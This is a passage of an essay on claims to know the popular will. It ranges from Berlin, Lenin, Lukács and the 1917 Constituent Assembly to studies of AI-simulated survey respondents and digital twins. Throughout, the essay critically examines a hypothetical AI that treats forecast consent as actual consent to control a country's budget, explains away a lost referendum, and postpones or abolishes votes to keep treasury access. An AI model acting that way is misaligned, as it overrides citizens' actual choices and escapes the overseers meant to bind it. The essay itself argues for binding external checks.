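In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin distinguishes two claims a ruler might make to a woman he is coercing. The first is that he is forcing her for her own good, which she is too blind to see. Berlin grants that such coercion may sometimes benefit her. The second is that he is not forcing her at all, because the policy is good for her and so she has willed it, whether she knows it or not. Berlin calls this second claim a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what she would choose if she were someone else with what she actually chooses.

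This applies to Rousseau even after a vote, since he tells outvoted citizens that they really willed the majority's decision. The AI's forecast misrepresents people less, since it counts the 16.8 million opponents as opponents and describes what people would choose as they are. But the AI treats the predicted choice of the other 23.2 million as one they have already made. That is a smaller step in the same direction as the one Berlin condemned, and he had a harsher case in mind.

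### A party that knows better than its class

Lenin gave the best-known argument for a vanguard party in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902). He held that workers left to themselves would develop only trade-union consciousness, meaning that they would organise for better wages, shorter hours and helpful laws but would not conclude that they had to overthrow the whole system. A disciplined party of committed revolutionaries would have to bring them that understanding from outside the struggle between workers and employers. The historian Lars Lih has argued that readers exaggerate Lenin's distrust of the workers, and that Lenin expected them to take up the message eagerly.

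Historians can test part of this argument by finding out whether workers without a socialist party ever came to want a revolution. The claim that the party understands workers' interests is much harder to test, because if most workers reject the party, a believer can say they have not yet got beyond trade-union consciousness.

Georg Lukács, a philosopher who had served in Hungary's short-lived communist government in 1919, made this idea more systematic in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He distinguished what workers actually think from the class consciousness a theorist can impute to them, meaning the thoughts and feelings they would have if they fully grasped their situation and the interests that arise from it. He insisted that this imputed consciousness is neither the sum nor the average of what individual workers think. He later wrote that he had meant much the same as Lenin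 had in 1902.

If 700 of a factory's 1,000 workers vote to accept a pay offer, a follower of Lukács can still say that their imputed class consciousness favours a strike. Neither a second ballot nor a survey of every worker in the country would prove him wrong. If the workers read Marx for a year and still preferred the pay offer, he could say that they had not fully understood Marx. The theory might be true, but no vote could count against it. In this case the usual contrast with the AI's forecast is fair.

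### An election the Bolsheviks lost

A party that holds such a theory may still make claims that a vote can test. After seizing power in Petrograd on 7 November 1917, the Bolsheviks called their government provisional until a Constituent Assembly, an elected body that was to decide how Russia should be governed, could meet. The previous government had already arranged the election, and the Bolsheviks let it go ahead.

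Voting began on 25 November, but many districts voted later. Women could vote, the ballot was secret, and turnout was around 60 percent. Historians generally regard it as the first free election in Russian history. Their vote totals differ slightly because the records are incomplete.

| Party | Votes (millions) | Share of votes | Seats (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Revolutionaries | 17.3 | 37.6% | 324 |
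| Bolsheviks | 10.7 | 23.3% | 183 |
| Ukrainian Socialist Revolutionaries | 5.8 | 12.7% | 110 |
| Constitutional Democrats (Kadets) | 2.1 | 4.6% | 16 |
| Mensheviks | 1.4 | 3.0% | 18 |

The Socialist Revolutionaries, who wanted to give the land to the peasants, won most of the countryside. The Bolsheviks came first in Petrograd and Moscow and took about two thirds of the votes of soldiers on the Western Front. These results supported the Bolsheviks' claim to lead the industrial workers fairly well but contradicted their claim to have the country behind them.

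Lenin had not dismissed the test beforehand as meaningless. Even on 14 December, in a speech printed as *Meeting Of The All-Russia Central Executive Committee* (1917), he said that, leaving the class war aside, he knew of no better institution than the Assembly for determining the people's will. But he argued that the class war could not be left aside, and that the people's interests stood above those of a democratic institution. He wanted the government to explain this to them, and predicted that "the people will approve our action". This forecast of consent had no date or number, and nobody held a vote to check it.

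### Lenin's case against the result

Later that month, Lenin (1917) explained in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly* why he thought the election had misrepresented the people's will. His most specific complaint was about the ballot. The Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up joint lists of candidates in October and then split. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries supported the Soviet government and the rest of the party opposed it, but in most places peasants could vote only for the joint list.

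He also argued that most voters could not yet have known what the October Revolution meant. The new government had only just published the secret treaties and opened peace talks, so the public had not had a chance to judge its war policy. The revolution was also still spreading through the villages and the army, where peasants and soldiers were replacing their old committees.

Leon Trotsky, who had helped Lenin take power, gives a similar account in *The Fate of the Constituent Assembly*. He says that about three quarters of the candidates on the joint lists were from the party's old right wing, and that peasants who thought they were voting for land were in effect voting for Alexander Kerensky, whose government had been arresting members of the local land committees.

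Historians accept much of the complaint about the lists. Oliver Radkey, who wrote a standard study of the election, concluded that the vote did not measure the strength of the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, and that opinion had probably moved left since the party drew up the lists. In Petrograd, Kazan and the Baltic Fleet, where the party's two wings ran separately, the left beat the right. Anthony D'Agostino has suggested that peasants might have preferred the left if they had been given that choice everywhere.

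It is much less clear that a fair ballot would have given Lenin's side a majority. The Bolsheviks were about 12.3 million votes short of half the total. To make up the difference, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries would have needed 71 percent of the votes for the main Socialist Revolutionary list, or 53 percent of that list's votes and the Ukrainian party's combined. The places with separate lists are a poor guide to how the villages would have voted, since the capital and the fleet were unusually radical. S. A. Smith points out that the split did not immediately turn the left wing into a large, well-organised party, and that the old party won back some local soviets, or councils, in 1918.

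The obvious remedy for a faulty ballot was another election with separate lists. Lenin called for new elections, but only if the Assembly first recognised Soviet power without reservation and accepted the government's policies on peace, land and workers' control. The deputies would have had to concede the main question before voters could decide it again. He also wrote that the interests of the revolution came before the Assembly's formal rights. By that principle, even an election with fair lists would not have bound the government.

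The Assembly met on 18 January 1918, after soldiers had fired on a march in its support. Its members elected Viktor Chernov, the Socialist Revolutionary leader, as chairman by 244 votes to 153, and voted 237 to 136 against endorsing the Soviet decrees. The Bolsheviks and then the Left Socialist Revolutionaries walked out. At about four in the morning, the commander of the guard told Chernov that the guards were tired and suggested everyone go home. The government did not let the deputies return. In the draft decree dissolving the Assembly, Lenin (1918) repeated that voters had been unable to choose between the two wings of the Socialist Revolutionary party.

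In *The Fate of the Constituent Assembly*, Trotsky also argues that a government formed by the Assembly's majority would have had no means of exercising power, and that a new rising would have overthrown it within weeks. He may well have been right, since the Bolsheviks had most of the nearby soldiers. But who could have won a fight is a different question from the one voters had been asked.

### The same returns as evidence

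Two years after the election, Lenin (1919) analysed the published returns in *The Constituent Assembly Elections and the Dictatorship of the Proletariat*. They came from 54 of the 79 constituencies and covered about 36 million votes. By his count, the Bolsheviks won 25 percent, the Socialist Revolutionaries, Mensheviks and similar parties won 62 percent, and the parties of landowners and business won 13 percent. He then asked how a party with a quarter of the votes had beaten parties with three quarters.

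His answer was that the Bolsheviks had their votes where they mattered most. In the city of Moscow they had 50 percent, against 8 percent for the Socialist Revolutionaries. They had almost half the votes in the armed forces, and on the Northern and Western fronts, close to the two big cities, they won more than a million votes to the Socialist Revolutionaries' 420,000. The returns also matched the course of the civil war, in which anti-Bolshevik armies did best in regions such as Siberia, the Urals and Ukraine, where the Bolsheviks had won only 10 to 12 percent.

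It is a little unfair to accuse Lenin of rejecting the figures when they hurt him and using them when they helped, because the joint lists confused the vote for the Socialist Revolutionaries but did not affect the Bolsheviks' own total, on which much of his analysis depends. His other complaint, that voters in November 1917 understood too little of the revolution for their votes to express their will, is weaker. If that were so, it would be odd that the same votes predicted so accurately which side they would take in the civil war.

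By 1919 he no longer relied on the faults of that election. He called universal suffrage an index of how well each class understood its problems, and said that civil war would solve those problems when voting could not. The proletariat, he wrote, expressed the real interests of the overwhelming majority of working people, even when it was a minority. He argued that most of its future allies would never declare their support in advance, so it should take power first, give the peasants land and win the majority afterwards.

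This last idea is closer to a consent forecast than Lukács's theory because it includes a prediction that people will approve of a government once they have lived under it. Lenin pointed to peasants who had welcomed the Red Army as liberators. He admitted that others had turned against the Bolsheviks over grain and the peace treaty with Germany, but he treated these changes of mind as wavering that experience would eventually end. He could have named a year for a free vote and said what share of the vote would show he was wrong. Russia's next multi-party parliamentary election took place in 1993.

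An AI that lost a referendum with 44 percent of the vote might use the same argument. It could say that voters had no experience of its budgets and that most would be glad of them by the third year. This might be true, but as long as the AI decides when people have had enough experience, it can postpone the next vote whenever it expects to lose.

### Leaders who cannot lose

The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller finds a related pattern among elected leaders in *What Is Populism?* (2016). He argues that politicians are populists only if they both criticise elites and claim that they alone represent the people. He calls this claim moral rather than empirical. Populists use "the people" to mean the real or decent people, so they exclude those who vote against them.

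This makes a defeat easy to explain. After Viktor Orbán lost the Hungarian election of 2002, he said that the homeland could not be in opposition. Müller observes that populists who lose tend to blame the institutions that produced the result, or say that the silent majority has not yet been able to speak. They often like referendums, but mainly as a way for the people to confirm what the leader already claims to know.

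Müller contrasts populists with Rousseau. For Rousseau, there is no general will until citizens take part, whereas a populist can infer the people's will from an idea of what a real Hungarian or a real American is like. Yet most of the leaders Müller discusses compete in elections, and some leave office when they lose. Orbán said that the homeland could not be in opposition, but although he could explain away his defeat in the 2002 election, he could not cancel the vote, and his government lost power.

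### Three ways to escape a test

These cases suggest that a ruler can avoid being proved wrong about the popular will by defining it so that no vote counts against the ruler's claim, by explaining away a bad result, or by no longer holding votes.

A consent forecast makes it hard to escape refutation by redefining whose will counts. Once the AI has published the question, the electorate and the threshold, no one can reinterpret the forecast as being about the "real people" or the workers' imputed consciousness without visibly changing the claim. Lukács and the populists Müller describes never accept such terms. This is the part of Popper's criterion that helps the AI most.

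Publishing the details in advance does less to stop a bad result from being explained away. It rules out the excuses that somebody thought of beforehand, but Lenin's best excuse came from a party split that happened after the lists were fixed. The AI could end up with a similar excuse. Suppose it forecasts 58 percent support in a June vote, then offers in May to cut the term from ten years to four, too late to change the ballot paper. It gets 44 percent and says that people voted on an outdated question. The complaint might be reasonable, but a forecast cannot settle whether it is. Someone other than the AI has to judge the complaint, and if they uphold it, the country should vote again on the corrected question. The AI should not have the budget in the meantime, or it would gain from every delay.

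A forecast gives no protection against a ruler who abolishes the vote. It may even make abolishing it more tempting, because a ruler confident of the result can call the vote a waste of money. The AI in the budget example does this. Its claim is far more precise than anything Lenin said about the peasants, but Lenin let the election take place.

For citizens, it matters more whether a result binds the ruler than whether the ruler's claim can be tested. Charles de Gaulle spoke of his bond with France in terms that no poll could have refuted. In April 1969 he said he would resign if he lost a referendum on regional government and the Senate. About 52 percent voted no, and he resigned the next day, so voters could remove him without being able to test his claim. The Bolsheviks made testable claims, and Russians tested them and found them partly false, but this did not change who governed.

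De Gaulle kept his word, but citizens are safer if they do not have to rely on a leader to do so. In October 1988 Augusto Pinochet, the military ruler of Chile, held a plebiscite on whether he should rule for another eight years, and lost, with 44 percent of the vote. Before the government had conceded, the air force chief, General Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the no side had won. Pinochet could not count on the other commanders to help him ignore the result, and he left the presidency in 1990, although he remained head of the army. The vote bound him largely because other people with power were prepared to act on it.

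An AI could be bound in a similar way if its access to the treasury ended on a fixed date, and officials it did not control could restore that access only after a yes vote. The accuracy of its forecasts would then matter much less. If it forecast that 58 percent would vote yes and only 44 percent did, it would lose access to the treasury, and the error would embarrass its programmers. Without these limits, even an AI that had never been wrong could keep its access after its first mistake.

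Nobody can know in advance that the forecasts will always be right, so a defender cannot assume that the binding vote would never change anything. An AI that expects to lose the vote also has a reason to avoid it, because the result would expose its lack of support. Rousseau designed his assemblies to guard against rulers in that position. The law fixed the dates, so a ruler could not stop the people from meeting without openly declaring himself a lawbreaker.

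## How closely AI forecasts match what people say and how they vote

No country has yet voted on whether to hand its budget to an AI, so there is no direct evidence of how well an AI would forecast such a vote. The nearest evidence comes from elections and surveys. By late 2026, researchers had made many comparisons between AI predictions and what real people said or did. AI predictions came close to real polls on a few questions that pollsters ask constantly, did somewhat worse than polls in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and were often far off on new questions.

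### How researchers build synthetic voters

A synthetic sample is a set of survey answers that an AI model produces by playing the part of respondents. In the simplest method, researchers give a language model a short description of a person, such as a 62-year-old white woman in Ohio who usually votes Republican, and ask how she would answer. They repeat this with a thousand or so descriptions and add up the answers.

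In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe THESEUS, a more elaborate method they built for the polling company Verasight. They first drew 1,000 adult citizens from American census data, so that each synthetic person had a real person's age, income, education and home area. They then added facts about the area, such as how it voted in 2020. The census does not ask about politics, so they used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and 2024 vote.

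They then gave each profile to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. One profile described a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, with a household income below $25,000, who called himself independent and very liberal and had not voted in 2024. For each profile, the model estimated the probability of each answer, for example a 65 percent chance that the person approved of Donald Trump, 30 percent that they disapproved and 5 percent that they didn't know. The researchers weighted the profiles to match the adult population and averaged the probabilities, as a pollster would with real answers.

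To make a digital twin, researchers give the model a long record of what one person has said, such as an interview transcript or answers to several hundred questions. They can then ask the twin and the person the same new questions and compare the answers. A thousand twins may get the national percentage right even if many of them are wrong about the people they copy, so researchers have to check both the national and the individual predictions.

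### Why success on past elections may be memory

In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of people who had taken part in American election studies between 2012 and 2020, and its predictions matched those people's votes about 90 percent of the time. But language models learn from news articles and encyclopedias, which contain many election results and polls, so a model asked how retired white men in Pennsylvania voted in 2020 may have been trained on the exit polls. Morris, Leff and Enns point out in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (18 November 2026) that a test on past results cannot distinguish skill from memory.

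The difference matters for a consent forecast because a first vote on AI rule would have no earlier results for the model to have memorized. In a fair test, the model must make its prediction before the outcome exists, and the 2026 midterms made such a test possible.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 competitive US Senate races. For each state, they drew 1,000 synthetic voters from a model of the population that matched the 2024 election result and current figures on party loyalty. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each synthetic voter would vote, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day. They then checked both the forecasts and polling averages from the date of the freeze against the returns reported by 5 November.

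The comparison uses the margin, the gap between the two main candidates' vote shares. If a Democrat wins by 52 to 48, the margin is 4 points, and a forecast that the Republican would win by 4 is off by 8 points. The typical miss in the table is a root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
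|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Calling one more winner out of 14 means very little, and neither method did especially well. The difference in the typical miss is more informative, although much of it comes from the lean the synthetic forecasts shared. The square of the typical miss equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses around it. Removing the lean leaves about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts (8.3² − 5.7² = 36.4, and the square root is 6.0) and 5.1 for the polls. So the synthetic voters were nearly as good as the polls at showing how races differed from one another. Their main fault was to put the whole country too far to the right, perhaps partly because the researchers had tied them to the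 previous election. Adding 5.7 points for the Democrats in every race would have corrected this, but nobody knew that figure until the votes were in.

Verasight also compared the synthetic voters with a large survey of real ones. The synthetic voters matched the direction of most differences between groups but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, all groups with weaker ties to a party. Votes in a referendum on AI rule might not follow party lines at all, and many more voters would then be hard to predict this way.

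Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it would lose business if synthetic surveys worked. Its researchers also built the synthetic method that performed worse, and a company that believed in synthetic voters might have built a better one. But they finalised the forecasts before the election, so they had less room to favour the result that suits them than they would have had in a test on old data.

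Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), academics at Amsterdam and Oxford, tried a different design for forecasting the House of Representatives elections in *Polling Without People*. The journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* included the work in its midterm forecasts in November. They gave their synthetic voters biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read, then took each one through stages modelled on how people are thought to answer survey questions. These voters favoured the Democrats more than voters described only by their demographics did, as the polls suggested they should, but the shift was much too large. The forecast gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

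That comparison uses polls rather than the election result. If the House polls were too Republican by the same 3.8 points as the Senate polls, the true lead would have been about 12.5 points and the forecast about 6 points too Democratic. Jonaitis and colleagues say leftward bias remains a problem, and they do not claim to have settled how accurate the method is.

In the same election, one team's synthetic voters were too Republican and another's were probably too Democratic. The direction of the error seems to depend on how the researchers set up the simulation, so correcting for a known political bias in language models would not be enough.

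In a two-option contest, a miss of 8.3 points on the margin is a miss of about 4 points on each side's share. If the AI forecasts 58 percent for yes in the budget example, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.15 points, yes would lose only about 3 percent of the time. But Senate races are a favourable case for forecasting, because the parties are old, most voters have chosen between them before, and newspapers have printed thousands of polls about them.

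### Familiar questions and new ones

The THESEUS experiment shows how much familiarity helps. Morris and colleagues used THESEUS to answer 16 questions that Verasight had also put to real people. Its estimates for each possible answer were off by an average of 1.8 points on whether Americans would vote for a Democrat or a Republican for Congress, and by 2.1 points on approval of Trump. A second real poll of 1,000 people might differ from the first by about as much.

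THESEUS's average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points, but it was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026, 11.0 on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and 9.2 on deporting all undocumented immigrants. Party, ideology and past votes account for more than 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval, but they don't help much in predicting whether someone has followed the news or how they would settle a trade-off they have never considered.

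The closest of the 16 questions to the AI's referendum is probably the one that asks how likely people would be to consider a candidate from a new party with an equal chance of winning. Voters have seldom or never had that choice. THESEUS missed by 10.1 points on this question.

Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Surveying more real people improves an estimate because chance errors cancel out, but simulating more people repeats the model's errors. An AI that simulated all 40 million adults in the budget example could still be off by 10 points.

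Morris and colleagues found that briefing the synthetic people on current events did not improve accuracy either. The synthetic people tended to converge on the national opinion the briefing implied. Asking the model to reason step by step about each person cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

In an earlier Verasight experiment, a model put the wrong side ahead on a question about relaxing zoning rules to build more homes, and it produced almost no "don't know" answers. The lack of "don't know" answers is a serious fault when forecasting a referendum on an unfamiliar subject, because people without an opinion may follow the campaign, copy their friends or stay at home.

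The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reached a similar conclusion in September. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with particularly large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look almost universal. Pew has a stake in the question, because its work is interviewing real people and it regards speaking to the public as essential.

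THESEUS had nearly the opposite fault with political parties. It underestimated how far left Democrats lean and how far right Republicans lean, which led to average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. These errors partly cancelled out, so the national figure was more accurate than the figure for either party. A forecast of 58 percent support could be right for the same reason and still be badly wrong about who the supporters were.

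The most favourable recent result comes from a commercial developer. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained a model on more than 12 million published results showing how groups in about 40 European countries answered surveys. The model correctly predicted whether a group would be above or below the national figure 84 percent of the time, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On new questions, the two Claude models did better than Imam's. Changing only 3 to 4 percent of a group's predicted answers would have made them match the real ones.

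But Imam told all the models the national result and asked only how each group differed from it, whereas a consent forecast has to predict the national result itself. Imam also tried a simple rule, which assumes that each group differs from the nation by as much as it did in the last survey. The rule works only if an earlier survey asked the same question. On surveys carried out after the release of the model he had started from, the rule beat his trained model and came close to the Claude models.

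### Right totals and wrong people

Suppose a model knows that 58 percent of adults will vote yes but knows nothing about any of them. It labels people at random until it has marked 58 percent as yes and 42 percent as no. The total is perfect. A yes voter has a 0.58 chance of getting the right label and a no voter a 0.42 chance, so the share of adults with the right label is

0.58² + 0.42² = 0.3364 + 0.1764 = 0.5128,

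or about 51 percent. In a country of 40 million adults, the model would wrongly mark about 9.7 million yes voters as no, and the same number of no voters as yes. If it marked everyone as yes, it would be right about more people, 58 percent of them, but its national forecast would be 100 percent.

A claim about a majority depends only on the total. But Dworkin's concession about the unconscious man covers only people who would have said yes, so to rely on it, the AI would need to identify those people. If its labels were random, its prediction that a particular citizen would have agreed would be little more reliable than a coin toss.

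Digital twins are supposed to be more accurate than this. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, twice, two weeks apart. A language model read what each person had said in the interview and predicted their survey answers.

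People gave the same answer both times in 79.5 percent of cases. The researchers therefore divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so a score of 1 means the twin predicts the person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, twins scored 0.83 when given the interview and 0.86 when also given the person's answers to other survey questions. In a revised version of the study, the scores with Claude Opus 5.5 were about 0.88 and 0.92.

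The scores somewhat overstate how well the twins predict people's answers. Always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, would be right 59.3 percent of the time and score about 0.75 (59.3 divided by 79.5, the percentage for people's own consistency). With the interview and the survey answers, Opus 5.5 was right 72.8 percent of the time, about two thirds of the way from 59.3 to 79.5, which is still a considerable achievement. Joon Sung Park, who led the study, also runs Simile.

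*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, found much less benefit from detailed personal data. The researchers used digital twins of about 2,000 Americans, each based on a person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. Twins based on the full set of answers were not measurably more accurate than twins based on only 14 demographic facts.

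The average correlation between people's answers and their AI twins' answers was 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Peng and colleagues compare this to the relation between height and intelligence. The twins also predicted group averages poorly. The researchers estimate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the true average as the average from ten real people would be.

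Two other studies used existing records from ordinary household panels. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, made digital twins of 500 Germans and reached correlations of up to 0.59, the best of these results. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, had models predict Dutch panel members' later answers from what those members had said before 2023.

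| Study | What counts as accurate | With a full personal record | With background facts only | With no personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | The same answer | 72.8% | 60.4% | 59.3%, always guessing the commonest answer |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness on the answer scale | 74.8% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Closeness on the answer scale | Up to 78.8% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
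| Jia and colleagues | The same answer | Up to 53.6% | Up to 51.5% | 47.8% |

Scores based on closeness look higher because a near miss gets most of the credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her AI twin answers 6, the twin scores 83 percent. Purely random answers scored 62.9 percent in the Columbia studies, so a score of 74.8 percent is less impressive than it appears.

The studies probably disagree mainly because some of them tested twins on subjects close to those covered in the data the twins were built from. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and that about four in ten more could be inferred from them. Peng and colleagues chose questions on new topics. Even in Park's study, the personal record did not improve predictions of how people would behave in games played for real money, where the twins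 did no better than a guess at the average. A citizen's medical history and her views on religion may likewise be of little help in predicting whether she would give an AI control of the budget.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) helps to explain how synthetic people can be wrong individually and yet look convincing as a group. Suchecki and Florès made a synthetic double for each of 14,000 people in 28 European countries and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The doubles' answers had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile.

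The doubles were more typical than people are. Two Portuguese nurses of the same age, with similar values, may disagree about immigration because of something that happened to one of them. The model tends to answer for both nurses as such nurses usually would. Asking it again doesn't recover the difference, since the variation in its answers between runs was only 12 percent of the variation among real people that the profile doesn't explain. Suchecki and Florès used two fairly small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

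In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) used 100 questions from each of two American surveys to measure how closely each real person's full set of answers matched that of the most similar synthetic person. All six models they tested left some real people without a close match. In the main test, the models did worse than a method that picked each answer separately at random, in line with the real percentages, and so ignored which opinions go together. Larger models and more detailed prompts sometimes closed that gap, but none did as well as an ordinary statistical model. The random method and the statistical model both had the advantage of using the real people's answers.

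These models leave out people with unusual combinations of views. Jia and colleagues also found that their twins were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers, and most accurate on questions that nearly everyone answers alike. If the AI relied on such models to learn why people opposed it, it might never come across the objections of a small religious community or of a trade unionist who votes conservative.

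Predicting most individuals correctly does not guarantee an accurate total either. The voting proxies described earlier were right about roughly 73 percent of adults but still reversed the overall result, because their errors did not cancel out.

### Forecasting events instead of simulating people

AI has done much better at forecasting world events, such as whether a government will fall or a central bank will raise interest rates. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year before that.

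This result differs from the 8-point miss in Senate races because the systems were doing different things. An AI that forecasts an event can read the news, study similar past events and consult published polls, while most of the synthetic samples described here were attempts to do without polls. To forecast a referendum accurately, an AI would probably combine whatever surveys existed with its knowledge of past campaigns, and it might do as well as the best human forecasters. But part of its accuracy would then come from real people having answered the question.

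An AI that forecasts as well as professionals can still be wrong. In 2016, polls put yes well ahead in Colombia's referendum on a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, but yes lost with 49.8 percent. A good human forecaster who relied on those polls would have expected yes to win, and an equally good AI would probably have predicted the same.

### What better models may fix

Some of the weaknesses are already shrinking. Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 brought Park's twins noticeably closer to the people they copied. Park and colleagues also trained an open model on some participants' records and answers, which raised its accuracy on people it had not seen to 75.2 percent, about four points below people's own consistency.

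Detailed personal records also reduce some distortions. Synthetic people given only demographic facts are too similar to one another, and their opinions follow their ideology too closely. In the Park study, using interviews and survey answers roughly halved these faults. The remaining distortions may not last, given how fast the models have changed.

Progress has been uneven, though. Morris and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was no better overall than its smaller version, and that combining it with a Claude model left the average error about the same. In the Park study, the newer model, Opus 5.5, was worse than GPT-4o on one measure. Given only demographic facts, GPT-4o produced answers that varied nearly as much as people's do, while Opus 5.5's varied much less.

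Collecting better records would be expensive too. Park's participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Paying 40 million adults that much would cost $2.4 billion, and it would be simpler to ask them how they would vote.

Changes in people's answers also limit how accurate any model can be. If one person in five changes her answer to a survey question within two weeks, some of the answers an AI has to predict are not yet fixed. These changes partly cancel out in a national total, so they limit predictions about individuals more than predictions about a country.

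Problems that arise because a question is new are harder to fix. Training a model on survey answers about AI rule would help, but someone would first have to carry out the survey, as Morris and colleagues note of new events in general. Many people would not have an opinion until a campaign gave them reasons to form one. To forecast the result before the campaign, the AI would have to predict how the arguments would change people's minds, and twins predict the size of such effects poorly. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, their best-informed prompted twins usually got the direction of the effect right but typically exaggerated its size almost fivefold.

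If the AI's typical error on such a question were 12 points instead of 4, a side forecast to get 58 percent would lose about one time in four. The error should fall as people answer more surveys and vote more often on AI rule, much as it has for presidential approval. The AI in the example would therefore be relying on the least reliable forecast, the one for a country's first vote.

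## Whether an accurate record answers the objection to self-certification

Suppose the AI in the budget example has forecast 300 elections and referendums around the world and named the winner every time. It now forecasts 58 percent support for its own control of the budget. This record makes the new forecast believable only if a vote on AI rule resembles the earlier votes and an AI that was honest about other people's power would also be honest about its own. Even then, someone could object that the AI should not judge its own claim.

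### Whether accuracy carries over

A large enough error would mean that the majority the AI predicts doesn't exist. In 2026, synthetic samples missed by about 2 points on questions that pollsters ask constantly and by 12.8 points on a less familiar one. If the AI's 58 percent is 2 points too high, 56 percent of adults, or 22.4 million people, are still in favour, but if it is 12.8 points too high, support is only 45.2 percent and 21.9 million people are against.

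We estimate the error to expect in predicting a vote by comparing it with past votes, which we can group in several ways. Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing a group the reference-class problem. An insurer asked to cover a smoker who runs marathons will quote one price if it groups her with smokers and another if it groups her with runners, and there may be too few marathon-running smokers to form a useful group of their own.

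The AI's referendum also belongs to several groups. The vote counts and typical errors in this table are invented, and the last column assumes errors follow a bell curve.

| Past votes in the group | Number | Typical error | Chance that yes loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All elections and referendums | 300 | 2 points | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Referendums | 40 | 5 points | 5% |
| Referendums on who should hold power | 5 | 9 points | 19% |
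| Votes on rule by an AI | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

Most votes in the top row, which the AI will naturally cite, were contests between established parties. The five referendums on who should hold power are more relevant, but they are too few to measure the error well. Their typical error was 9 points, which is compatible with a long-run error of about 6 to 22 points. At 22 points, yes would lose more than a third of the time.

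Every vote is new in some respect, and a defender of the AI could point out that forecasters usually cope. But they cope when whatever made their earlier forecasts accurate, such as stable party loyalties, still applies. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares a language model's estimates with real answers to 84 survey questions about policy. A forecaster could do well on all 84 without ever having predicted whom people would accept as a ruler.

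The same model can predict the same people's answers well on one question and badly on the next. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared people with their digital twins in 12 behavioural experiments, using the Columbia data on about 2,000 Americans. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to judge the same option differently when its description changes. The effects were fairly close, with people's answers moving by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. Another tested sunk costs, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it. There, people's answers moved by 0.62 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.91 in the opposite direction. The twins' answers moved in the wrong direction in four of the 12 experiments, although in two of those the effect was close to zero.

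Correcting for past errors helps only if the new forecast is biased in the same direction as earlier ones. Wang and colleagues point out that applying a correction from one population to another requires extra assumptions, including that the model's errors are stable between them.

Market researchers have a similar problem, which *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) calls a cold start. Before a survey begins, a firm has its questions and the model's predictions, but doesn't know how closely those predictions will match people's answers. The model might be good at predicting who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte but bad at predicting who wants to ban gas stoves, in which case an efficient firm would interview more people about the stoves. By the same reasoning, a government most needs people's answers in a referendum on AI rule, the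 one vote that the AI proposes to skip.

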